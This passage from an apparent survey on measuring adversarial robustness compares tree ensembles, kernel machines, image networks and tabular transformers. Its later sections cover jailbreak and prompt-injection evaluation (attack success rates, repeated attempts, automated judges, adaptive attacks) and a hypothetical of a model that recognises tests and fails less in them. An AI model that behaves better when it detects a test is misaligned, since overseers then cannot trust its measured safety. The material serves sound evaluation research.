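Model A is more robust than model B on an input if A's r* is larger. An evaluator with only bounds can conclude this when a lower bound on A's r* exceeds an upper bound on B's, if both bounds use the same inputs, norm and feature scaling. An exact value counts as both a lower and an upper bound. The same rule applies to averages over a set of inputs. To conclude that A has higher robust accuracy at a fixed ε, the evaluator needs A's certified accuracy to exceed B's accuracy under attack.

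Suppose attacks find an average distance of 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B. B's average r* is then at most 0.20, but A's could be 0.05 if the attack worked badly on A. A proof that A's average r* is at least 0.25 would show that A's average is larger. Better attacks couldn't prove which average is larger, because they can only lower the two upper bounds.

Someone who prefers one general procedure for all models can reply that this is too strict. If an attack overstated every model's r* by the same factor, say two, the figures would be wrong but the ranking would be right. Whether the ranking can be trusted therefore depends on whether the factor stays roughly the same from one model to the next.

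### Four attacks on one tree model

Zhang and colleagues measured this factor for tree ensembles, where a mixed-integer program can supply the exact answer. One of their models was a conventionally trained boosted-tree model for all ten MNIST digits, with 200 trees per digit. The table shows the average L∞ distance each method found.

| Method | What it uses | Average distance | Multiple of exact r* |
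|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program | Tree structure | 0.014 | 1 |
| LT-Attack, their own method | Tree structure | 0.029 | 2.07 |
| Cube, a random search | Scores | 0.056 | 4 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 0.117 | 8.36 |
| SignOPT | Labels | 0.195 | 13.93 |

The exact program took about six minutes per image, while LT-Attack took about a quarter of a second. Because the exact program was so slow, it was run on 50 images and the attacks on 500, so the multiples are approximate.

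The ratio of an attack's distance to the exact distance also changes with the data and the training. HopSkipJump's distance was 1.15 times the exact one on breast cancer records and about 29 times on Webspam. On boosted trees trained to resist attacks on the same ten digits, it was 1.44 times. Robust training raised the average HopSkipJump distance about threefold, from 0.117 to 0.389, while the exact average rose about nineteenfold, from 0.014 to 0.270. No fixed correction could make such figures accurate, even within a single model class.

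### Why knowing the leaves helps

An input reaches one leaf in every tree, and Zhang and colleagues call the list of these leaves a leaf tuple. All inputs with the same tuple lie in one box and get the same prediction. LT-Attack moves from box to box:

1. Start from an input with a wrong label and find its leaf tuple.
2. Find the point in that tuple's box closest to x.
3. Identify the trees whose own boxes have an edge at this point. Only a change in one of these trees can bring the search closer to x.
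4. Try replacing the leaf of each such tree with every other leaf that is compatible with the rest of the tuple.
5. Move to the closest resulting box that still has a wrong label, and repeat until no replacement gets closer.

The three-tree ensemble from the section on trees shows the difference this makes. Tree A votes +1 if x₁ exceeds 0.5, tree B if x₁ exceeds 0.8, and tree C if x₂ exceeds 0.6. The input x = (0.4, 0.1) has an r* of 0.4 in L2. Suppose both kinds of search start at (0.9, 0.9), where all three trees vote +1.

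LT-Attack finds that the closest point to x in this box is (0.8, 0.6), at a distance of 0.64, and that B and C have edges there. Switching C to its other leaf keeps the majority at +1 and moves the closest point to (0.8, 0.1), at the true distance of 0.4.

A label-only search instead follows the line towards x and meets the boundary at about (0.71, 0.6). It then moves along this edge to the corner at (0.5, 0.6), 0.51 from x, and gets stuck. Label-only searches can get stuck like this on any boundary made of steps.

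LT-Attack can also get stuck. From (0.6, 0.7) it reaches the same corner, and getting closer would require B and C to change together. Zhang and colleagues therefore start it from 20 random points, but the result is still an upper bound, about twice the exact value in the digit example.

### When the order flips

A hypothetical case shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a tree model has a true r* of 0.010 and a neural network has one of 0.050. If HopSkipJump overstates the trees' r* by a factor of 8.36, the measured value is 0.084. If a gradient attack overstates the network's by a factor of only 1.05, the measured value is 0.053. The trees now appear more robust, although an attacker needs a change five times larger to fool the network. In general, the ranking reverses when the ratio between the overstatement factors is larger than the ratio between the true distances. Here the first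 ratio is about eight and the second is five.

Even the same attack can rank two models' robustness wrongly. Zhang and colleagues ran the Cube attack on boosted trees and random forests for nine datasets, and on two of them it ranked the less robust model as the more robust one.

| Dataset | Model | Exact r* | LT-Attack | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | Boosted trees | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.143 |
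| MNIST, 2 against 6 | Random forest | 0.121 | 0.130 | 0.135 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Boosted trees | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.038 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

The differences under Cube are small, and the figures for the two models come from different numbers of images. The safest reading is that the models appear about equally robust under Cube, even though the forest's r* is actually about twice as large.

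The test gives the right answer here without an exact value for the boosted trees. On the digits, the forest's exact value of 0.121 exceeds the 0.097 that LT-Attack found for the boosted trees, so the forest is more robust. The 0.143 that Cube found would not have settled the comparison, because it is above 0.121.

Models from quite different classes can also pass the test. The robustly trained trees for ten digits had an average r* of 0.270 in L∞. Their robust accuracy at an ε of 0.3 is therefore at most 90%, because the average would be above 0.27 if more than 90% of the images had an r* of at least 0.3. The certified MNIST network in the section on neural networks keeps at least 93.32% accuracy at the same ε, so it is more robust than the trees there. However, these bounds are only about three points apart, and the trees' average comes from a sample of at most 1,000 images.

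### Eight models and two digits

Kantchelian and colleagues' 2016 comparison is still the broadest one with exact values. Their models distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s using 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. The researchers tuned each model for the lowest error on the 1,990 test images, then picked 100 test images that all the models classified correctly. For each image, they looked for the smallest change, measured in L0, L1, L2 and L∞, that would flip the predicted label.

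| Model | Test error | Distance reported |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with an L1 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| 1,000 boosted trees | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest of 80 trees | 0.20% | Exact |
| Convex polytope machine, which takes the highest of 30 linear scores for each digit | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | Best attack |
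| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | Best attack |
| Boosted trees hardened with altered images | 0.20% | Best found in an hour |

They concluded that the two ordinary tree ensembles were the most fragile models in every norm and that the support vector machine was apparently the hardest to fool, but only some of their rankings pass the test.

| Ranking | Evidence | Does it follow? |
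|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trees below the linear models and the polytope machine | Exact against exact | Yes |
| Linear model with an L1 penalty below the one with an L2 penalty | Exact against exact | Yes |
| Hardened trees below ordinary boosted trees in L1, L2 and L∞ | Upper bound below an exact value | Yes |
| Ordinary trees below the neural network and the support vector machine | Exact value below an upper bound | No |
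| Support vector machine above all other ordinary models | Upper bound above exact values | No |
| Neural network about equal to the polytope machine | Upper bound close to an exact value | Only that the network is no more than about as robust |
| Hardened trees above the support vector machine in L0 | Upper bound against upper bound | No |

The trees are still probably more fragile than the neural network. Negligible L1 or L2 changes fooled the trees, so the claim would be wrong only if the attack on the network had greatly overestimated the smallest change needed to fool it. But the network used tanh units, which can saturate and hide their gradients, and nobody checked how large the overestimate was. A robustness certificate for this small network would have removed the doubt.

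The experiment also compares one model from each class, and training can affect robustness more than the class does. On the ten-digit task, robust training increased the boosted trees' r* by far more than ordinary boosted trees and forests differed in Zhang's results. Even a comparison that passes the test covers only two trained models, so it is weak evidence about boosted trees or neural networks in general.

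### Different norms, different winners

The ranking of two models can also depend on the norm, even when both have exact values, because the norm determines which changes count as small. Kantchelian's hardened trees are a probable example. They became easier to fool in L1, L2 and L∞ but apparently harder to fool in L0, so whether they are more robust than the ordinary boosted trees depends on the attacker.

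For tabular data, the choice of scale can also change which model ranks as more robust. Suppose model A changes its prediction when a patient's age changes by 5 years, and model B when the patient's income changes by $6,000. If ages run from 0 to 100 and incomes from 0 to $200,000, dividing by the range gives distances of 0.05 for A and 0.03 for B, so A is more robust. But a few very high incomes can stretch the range. If the standard deviations are 20 years and $12,000, dividing by those instead gives 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B, so B is more robust.

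### Distances based on an attacker's costs

For security data, researchers can choose the scale based on how hard or expensive each change is for the attacker. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* for a model that detects spam links on Twitter using 25 features. They rated the difficulty or expense of raising and of lowering each feature, using four categories. A spammer can easily post fewer tweets, but posting many more makes the account look suspicious. Lowering the number of domains that share a landing-page server is expensive, because the spammer has to rent more servers that ignore complaints.

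The distance is a weighted sum of the changes. In one version the weight is 1 for a change of negligible cost, 2 for low cost, 4 for medium cost and infinite for high cost, which rules the change out. Raising the tweet count by 0.1 of its range adds 0.4 to the distance, and lowering it by 0.1 adds 0.1. Under L1 both add 0.1. The exact program for trees can minimise this distance as easily as a norm.

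The table shows average distances for five of their boosted-tree models.

| Training | Accuracy | L1 | L2 | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Against L∞ changes of up to 0.03 | 96.59% | 0.046 | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| Against L∞ changes of up to 0.1 | 91.89% | 0.079 | 0.062 | 0.156 |
| Cost-based, smaller limits | 98.24% | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| Cost-based, another set of limits | 97.82% | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.104 |

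The model with the smaller cost-based limits is less robust than the first L∞ model in L1 and L2 but more robust when measured by the attacker's cost. The ranking also depends on the weights. If high-cost changes are allowed at a weight of 3, the same as medium-cost ones, the L∞ model is again more robust, with 0.070 against 0.051.

The last model in the table beats the first L∞ model on every distance the researchers tried and is also more accurate, so it avoids the problem. The model trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.1 has the largest distances of the five, but it flags 12% of harmless links as spam, compared with under 3% for the last model. Anyone comparing r* without considering accuracy would choose the 0.1 model.

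### Trees against tabular foundation models

Recent work compares trees with tabular foundation models, which are transformers trained on huge numbers of artificial tables. Given labelled rows and a new row, these transformers predict the new row's label without further training. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, alongside trees and other neural networks.

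Their main attack runs a gradient attack and then a genetic search, both of which keep each record plausible. Only the genetic search works on tree models. They also tested every model on records altered to fool a different model. The table gives accuracy on the positive class of a credit dataset, including accuracy on records altered to fool VIME, a neural network for tabular data.

| Model | No attack | Direct attack | Records made against VIME |
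|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 6.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 10.2% | 8.8% |

The forest looks by far the most robust of the four models under the direct attack, but it drops to last place when tested on records made to fool another model. Those records fooled it far more often, so the genetic search had evidently missed many of its failures. The search's results also depend on the number of steps it runs. On a dataset of web addresses, raising that number from 50 to 200 more than halved the accuracy of both foundation models.

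All of these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so none of the rankings passes the test. For the tree models, a verifier can use their structure to compute the missing lower bounds. If it certified robust accuracy of between 9.0% and 10.2% for XGBoost, that would show XGBoost is more robust than TabPFNv2 on this dataset. Showing that TabPFNv2, a transformer, is more robust than the forest would require certifying it above 6.5%, and randomised smoothing could do that only for a smoothed copy of the model.

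In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) used the same attack on TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost. For each model, they trained a small neural network to imitate its predicted probabilities, ran a 50-step gradient attack on that network, and tested the altered records on the original model. They also tested random noise of the same maximum size to see how much of the effect came from the direction of the attack's changes.

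The gap between the success rates of the attack and of random noise is a useful check on the attack, but it would be a poor robustness score. On one network-intrusion dataset, TabICL's gap fell from 0.351 at an ε of 0.05 to 0.006 at 0.5. It fell because random noise fooled the model almost as often as the attack did at the larger ε, not because the model had become more robust. XGBoost's gap was largest at an ε of 0.3 on this dataset and at 0.1 on another, so a ranking by gap depends on ε and on the data.

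The shared procedure doesn't make the results equally tight either. The imitations agreed with their victims on 98% to 99% of unaltered records, but that is weak evidence that a smooth network has its boundary in the same places as a set of trees. The researchers list the lack of true gradients from the victims as a limitation. They also let the attack change every feature, so some altered records may not correspond to possible network traffic.

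Comparing models on fixed, altered data avoids the problem of bounds, because both models are tested on the same records, with no search that could fall short. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost this way on 49 datasets, with ten random seeds each. The remaining uncertainty is statistical, so the result needs a confidence interval instead of a pair of bounds.

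| Data | TabPFN | XGBoost | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.854 | 0.828 | 0.026 (0.010 to 0.047) |
| "Hub poison" | 0.828 | 0.782 | 0.046 (0.030 to 0.066) |
| "Soft exponential" distortion | 0.810 | 0.796 | 0.014 (0.002 to 0.025) |
| Rank distortion | 0.756 | 0.737 | 0.020 (−0.014 to 0.051) |

TabPFN scored higher than XGBoost under all eight alterations, though for the rank distortion the interval includes zero. But TabPFN was already ahead on unaltered data. Relative to its own score on unaltered data, XGBoost lost more than TabPFN under hub poison (0.046 against 0.026) and less under the other two alterations in the table. The results support choosing TabPFN for data altered in these ways, but they give no information about r*.

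### Image models

Convolutional networks and transformers both have gradients, so the same attack runs on both. The larger problem in comparing them has been unequal size and training. Early studies often compared large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks, according to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026). In 2021, Bai and colleagues matched the sizes and training of a transformer and a ResNet-50. The difference in robustness under PGD and AutoAttack then disappeared, though the transformer still did better on corrupted and unusual images, according to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025).

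The ranking can still change with the training method. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit with its own benchmark, found adversarially trained transformers more robust than convolutional networks under AutoAttack, leaving out the largest models to keep the comparison fair. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists another study in which transformers were more robust when trained with a special penalty. Both results are based only on attacks. Attacks made for one kind of network transfer poorly to the other, so testing both with attacks made for a convolutional network would favour the transformer.

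Kernel machines, the class that includes Kantchelian's support vector machine, again ranked first for robustness in November 2026. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) concluded that they are naturally more robust than neural networks. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 40/255, while an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%.

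This evidence also comes only from attacks. The researchers used just one part of AutoAttack, the version of Auto-PGD that maximizes cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein had found that this attack, used alone, could overestimate robust accuracy by up to 89 percentage points. Two other Gaussian kernel machines, trained with different losses, had robust accuracy of only 12.5% and 16.2% on the same task. Either the training loss has a large effect on robustness, or the attack works much less well on one of the three machines.

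Yadav and colleagues checked for gradient masking with an attack that needs only the model's scores. They found masking in one family, which approximates the Laplacian kernel with random features, and saw no sign of it in the others. They acknowledge that attacks designed for neural networks may overstate the robustness of kernel machines, but think this unlikely because their scores should change smoothly.

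For each of 388 images of clothing, they also divided the smallest change that fooled the kernel machine by the smallest that fooled the other model. Both figures are upper bounds on r*, so their ratio can be higher or lower than the true ratio. If the attack overstates r* by a factor of 3 for the kernel machine and 1.5 for the network, the ratio is twice its true value.

A crude certificate is easy to calculate for a Gaussian kernel, although certification has been described as difficult for kernel machines. The steepest slope of such a kernel is √(2γ/e), where γ sets its width, or about 0.17 for the γ of 0.04 in Kantchelian's model. Multiplying this slope by the sum of the absolute weights on the training points gives a Lipschitz constant for the score, and dividing the margin by that constant gives a lower bound on r* in L2. The bound would usually be far too low because it assumes that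 every training point changes the score at its maximum rate and in the same direction. Even a loose lower bound would give a ranking some support.

### An experiment that could settle it

The dispute between class-specific and general metrics is partly about how much a general attack's overstatement of robustness varies between model classes on the same data, which researchers can measure. Zhang's results give a first indication. The factor by which Cube overstated robustness differed by as much as 2.6 times between boosted trees and forests on the same dataset, even though these models are closely related.

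A full experiment would start from Kantchelian's design and fill its gaps. It would train linear models, one-nearest-neighbour classifiers, forests, boosted trees and small ReLU networks on several datasets, each with ordinary and robust training. All of these have methods that compute r* exactly. Kernel machines would need a certificate to bound r* from below and a strong attack to bound it from above. The researchers would use the same inputs, scaling and norms for every model, then run one label-only attack on all of them with the same number of queries.

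The result would be a safety margin for comparing models with general attacks. If the overstatement factors on a dataset stayed within 1.5 times of each other, an evaluator could trust the order of any two models whose measured distances differed by more than a factor of 1.5. If the overstatement factors differed by eight times, as in the hypothetical case, a label-only attack could not rank most pairs of models, and evaluators would need bounds from each model's own structure. Exact methods work only for small models, so applying the margin to a large network would still be an extrapolation.

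## Which measures carry over to language models

A language model that sorts emails into "spam" and "not spam" is a classifier, and most of the earlier measures apply to it once someone has defined the size of a change to a text. Robustness is harder to measure in a model that writes its own answers. Words can't change by tiny amounts, and because a question may have many acceptable answers, there is no single correct label for an attack to change.

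Most services also choose each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request once in 50 tries, a safe answer can become a harmful one with no change to the request, which undermines r* as a measure. The natural measure is then the probability of a failure rather than the size of the change needed to cause one.

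### What survives of the earlier measures

Computing a language model's gradients requires its weights, and a small step along the gradient leads to a point that corresponds to no token, so the gradient can only suggest which tokens to try. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests per model. According to one automated judge, a gradient attack succeeded in 40 of the 150 cases, while an attack that needed neither gradients nor weights succeeded in 56. Both attacks produced one final answer per request. An evaluator who used only the gradient attack would have overestimated the models' robustness.

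Certificates carry over to language models only for small edits. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* proves that the rate of undesirable outputs under attack is at most the share of inputs whose output a small edit can change. If the model already fails on 1% of unaltered inputs, this limit rises by one percentage point. The proof does not cover an attacker who inserts a whole paragraph. Even small edits produce too many variants to check by running the model on each one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about a million variants that differ in one token and about 475 billion that differ in two.

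Randomised smoothing avoids this search, but it needs a majority label. A filter that marks text as safe or unsafe can produce one, but a hundred free-text answers may all be worded differently, leaving no majority. Attention limits the use of Lipschitz certificates, as described in the section on neural networks.

To run a label-only search on a language model, an attacker needs a judge, a person or program that decides whether each answer counts as a failure. The model and judge together act as a classifier with two labels, and the attacker can search for prompts that flip the label. The result depends on the judge as well as the model.

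Testing on changed data carries over best. Evaluators can give any model a question that has been reworded, contains typos or lists its options in a different order, but they must check that the meaning has stayed the same.

### Attack success rate

The usual robustness measure for language models is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the intended answer. It normally counts requests, not attempts, so a request may count as a success even if only one of many attempts worked.

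Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They liken the rate to the survival rate in a drug trial, which estimates an underlying probability. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would be misleading. Two attack success rates are likewise comparable only if they estimate the same kind of probability and each estimate is accurate.

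The set of requests determines what the probability refers to. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that an earlier study had treated as violations of AI companies' policies. Some were harmless, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about politics, they considered only one a clear violation. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests had counted as successes without any attack, partly because many deserved an answer.

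Small test sets also make comparisons less reliable. With 50 requests, a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of seven points, so two models' rates must differ by about 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

### The number of attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

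If each attempt at an attack independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 87% for 100. One evaluator could therefore report 2% and another 87% for the same model and attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison, where a new attack scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new attack could draw 392 answers per request, while the established one got a single answer. With 392 draws, even a 1% chance of success per answer becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. They also sent the 160 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Drawing 50 answers to each, at a setting that makes token choice very random, gave a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had scored 88% with about as many attempts, though with a different judge.

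Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect with Llama 2, which answered none of their 50 unaltered requests when it had one attempt at each. When it had 100 attempts, it answered 50% of them according to an automated judge, and about 42% according to an informal check by hand.

An evaluator can't use the formula to convert one rate into the other without knowing how the chance of success varies between requests. These three invented models all have a 2% success rate with one attempt.

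| Chance of success per attempt | Rate with 1 attempt | Rate with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% on every request | 2% | 87% |
| 4% on half the requests, 0% on the rest | 2% | 49% |
| 100% on one request in 50, 0% on the rest | 2% | 2% |

It is best to give every attack and model the same number of attempts and report the attack success rate at several such limits. This is like plotting robust accuracy against ε, and here too the ranking can change along the curve. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues measured 64% for an attack that could draw up to 25 answers and 32% for another that drew one. When both could draw up to five, the first attack's rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. The change also left the first attack with fewer starting points, so the number of answers may not fully explain the reversal.

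Some researchers count an attack as successful only if it works repeatedly on the same request. *The Great Pretender* (2026) defines the success rate in terms of k, the number of times an attack must succeed on a request, and finds that the rate can fall sharply as k rises from 1 to 10. An attack that works half the time on a request has a 50% chance of succeeding on one attempt, but only about a 0.1% chance of succeeding on ten in a row.

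Another option is to count the attempts an attacker needs. In a public contest, *LLMail-Inject* (2025) found that teams made an average of 506 submissions before first getting past a defence that used a language model as a detector, compared with 89 for a text classifier. But the average includes only teams that eventually succeeded, so a defence that stopped all but a few quick teams would look weak. The empirical robustness score described at the start has the same flaw.

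### The judge

When an attack flips a classifier's label, the failure is certain. When a judge reports a success, the judge may be wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues scored their eight attacks with three automated judges. One attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. It ranked first of the eight by the first method and last by the second. One model only translated the request in 31 of its 50 final answers. No judge was always the strictest, since another attack scored 0% with a trained classifier and 37% with the language model.

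A judge can also favour one model over another. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If its TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% on the first model, the measured rate is 46%. If they are 90% and 30% on the second, it is 60%. The second model appears less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

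An evaluator who knows a judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) can recover the true attack success rate, α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and attack, but researchers rarely do this.

Automated judges can make large errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them. Four other judges then scored a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average they did little better than guessing. One of them correctly scored 45% of one model's answers to unaltered requests and 58% of another's. These figures probably exaggerate the errors in ordinary use, because the sample left out every answer that the original judge had considered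 safe, including easy refusals.

Such mistakes become more likely with repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and an attack counts as successful when any of 100 answers is flagged, the measured success rate will be 63% even for a model that never gives a harmful answer. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest success rate, which worked by drawing very many answers, had the lowest after a correction for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request. If 22% of flagged answers are really harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is really harmful is 22% with one flagged answer and 71% with five.

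Using several judges may not help. The paper found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test sends every model the same prompts, which makes it easy to repeat. An adaptive test changes its prompts in response to the model or its defences, as a real attacker would. Several recent studies found that fixed tests understate the risk.

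*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. *CART* (2026) found higher failure rates with adaptive tests than with fixed ones for every model it tested, in all three benchmark groups. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), some defences with low attack success rates on a fixed test had rates of up to 50% on an adaptive one. However, the fixed test had 420 cases and the adaptive one used 40 known to be vulnerable, so part of that gap comes from the choice of cases.

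The same pattern appears in more capable models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed attacks succeeded in at most 0.2% of 50,000 attempts (100 successes), while adaptive attacks succeeded far more often.

The study also warns against treating refusal as robustness. Fable 5 seemed more robust than Opus 4.8 under one adaptive attack largely because it refused more often. Under another attack, the models still differed in robustness on the prompts they answered. Attacks on a model that refuses everything have a success rate of zero, so the attack success rate should be reported with the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

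Adaptive tests find more failures, but they do not measure all models equally well. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes automated attacks on language models as less reliable than PGD is on image classifiers, and reports that human experts still found failures the automated attacks missed. Even with a perfect judge, a success rate is therefore only a lower bound on the risk. The comparison test from the last section would also need an upper bound on the risk for one of the models, and nobody can yet calculate that bound for free-text answers.

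### Consistency when the wording changes

Consistency metrics measure how stable a model's answers are when no attacker is involved. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions from four benchmarks, each asked in several wordings. Decoding was deterministic, so any change in the answer came from the wording. People who checked about 1,250 rewordings agreed that 92% to 98%, depending on the dataset, had exactly the same meaning as the original.

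Accuracy rarely changed by more than about five points, but many individual answers changed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, one small model scored 16.9% both on the original wording and when the majority result across all wordings counted. Yet the two results differed on 23% of the questions. Some right answers became wrong and as many wrong ones became right, while others switched between a wrong answer and no attempt.

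These metrics can be misleading on their own, as some of the results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, show.

| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Questions with mixed results across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.4% | 5.0% |

The two smallest models look the most consistent because they almost never attempt an answer. Faghih and colleagues therefore also report the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording, which a model can't raise by being consistently wrong. That share depends on the number of wordings, just as a success rate depends on the number of attempts. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each wording correctly would get 59% of questions right in all five wordings, or 35% in all ten.

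Other scores also fail to distinguish consistently right answers from consistently wrong ones. *RoParQ* (2025) bases its score, XParaCon, on the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings of each question. The standard deviation is 0.47 when two of the three answers are right, and zero when all three are right or all three are wrong. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) uses the entropy of the answers, scaled so that full agreement scores 1. If a model answers four versions of a question with A, A, A and B, it scores 0.59, and if it gives the same wrong answer to all four, it scores 1.

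That paper also reports how often answers were consistent but wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher rate than GPT-5.5 when questions were paraphrased (6.4% versus 5.3%), but a lower rate when they were negated (0.2% versus 6.3%).

A model can also perform unevenly across topics. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) introduces HARMONY, a metric for how well one overall score represents the parts of a benchmark. It works for closed models if the evaluator divides the benchmark into topics in advance. HARMONY scales the differences between topics by their typical size, so it does not show how large they are. By its formula, a model with accuracies of 88%, 90% and 92% on three equal topics scores about 0.98, and so does one with 50%, 70% and 90%.

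For free text, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* proposes a score that uses the model's probabilities:

1. Record the model's answer to the original prompt.
2. At each token of that answer, compare the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens after the original prompt and after an edited one. The difference runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).
3. Average the differences over the whole answer.
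4. Take the edit with the largest average, and subtract that average from one.
5. Average the result over many prompts.

This score can detect instability that doesn't change the label, but it is not yet suitable for comparing models. Companies that sell access to closed models don't provide the full probabilities, and the result depends on which answer serves as the reference. If the differences over a three-token answer are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.8. Three more tokens with no difference would raise it to 0.9, so a model that writes longer, more predictable answers could score higher for that reason alone.

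The paper tested the score on one model, GPT-4o-mini, with 20 prompts and five small edits of each. The average was 0.115, with a standard deviation of 0.139 across prompts. But the trial let the model write a new answer after each edit instead of making it follow the recorded one. Once the two answers diverge, the calculation compares unrelated tokens, which lowers the score. Trying only five edits raises it, so the reported average could be too low or too high.

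Consistency scores allow comparisons between models when every model gets the same questions, the same number of checked rewordings and the same decoding settings, and when accuracy is reported with the scores.

### Models that recognise a test

All these measures assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this in its section on "verbalized metagaming", where a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. In September 2026, OpenAI clarified that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this result together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

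If a model recognises some tests and behaves better in them, the measured failure rate is too low. Suppose model A fails on 6% of requests in use and never recognises a test. Model B fails on 10%, but recognises half of the test requests and never fails on those. The test gives 6% for A and 5% for B, so B ranks as safer although it fails more often in use. More requests or a better judge would not correct this, because the error comes from B behaving differently in the test than in use.

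## How to choose a metric for a given model class

The change a model must withstand determines what to measure, while the model class and how much of the model the evaluator can see determine how to measure it. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two medical studies that used convolutional networks and the same performance measure. In one, the developers used six attacks to test a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides. In the other, the developers trained a network on Chinese chest X-rays to detect signs of tuberculosis, then tested it on American ones. Although the model class was the same, neither test could have replaced the other because they measured robustness to different changes.

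The evidence in the earlier sections supports this procedure:

1. Decide what may change and which outputs must stay the same.
2. Choose a distance and a scale that fit the change.
3. List the access available: labels, scores, gradients, or the full structure.
4. Calculate r* exactly if that takes a reasonable time. Otherwise, report an upper and a lower bound.
5. To choose between model classes, compare the bounds and test every model on the same changed data. If the bounds don't settle the order, add one label-only attack, after measuring its error on small models whose r* is known.
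6. Check the results for signs that a metric does not fit the model.

### What may change

| What may change | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The input, because someone wants a wrong answer | A borrower overstates their income | r*, or robust accuracy at a fixed ε |
| The input, by accident | A clerk mistypes a figure | The share of realistic errors that flip the prediction |
| The data the model meets | A recession changes who applies for loans | Performance on changed data, next to performance on the original |
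| The model's learned probabilities | The training data has few records of a rare disease | The smallest change to the probabilities that can flip the prediction |

Worst-case measures can also be useful when there is no attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a search for the worst case might find one. If rare failures are tolerable, the flip rate is more informative, because r* does not measure how often failures happen.

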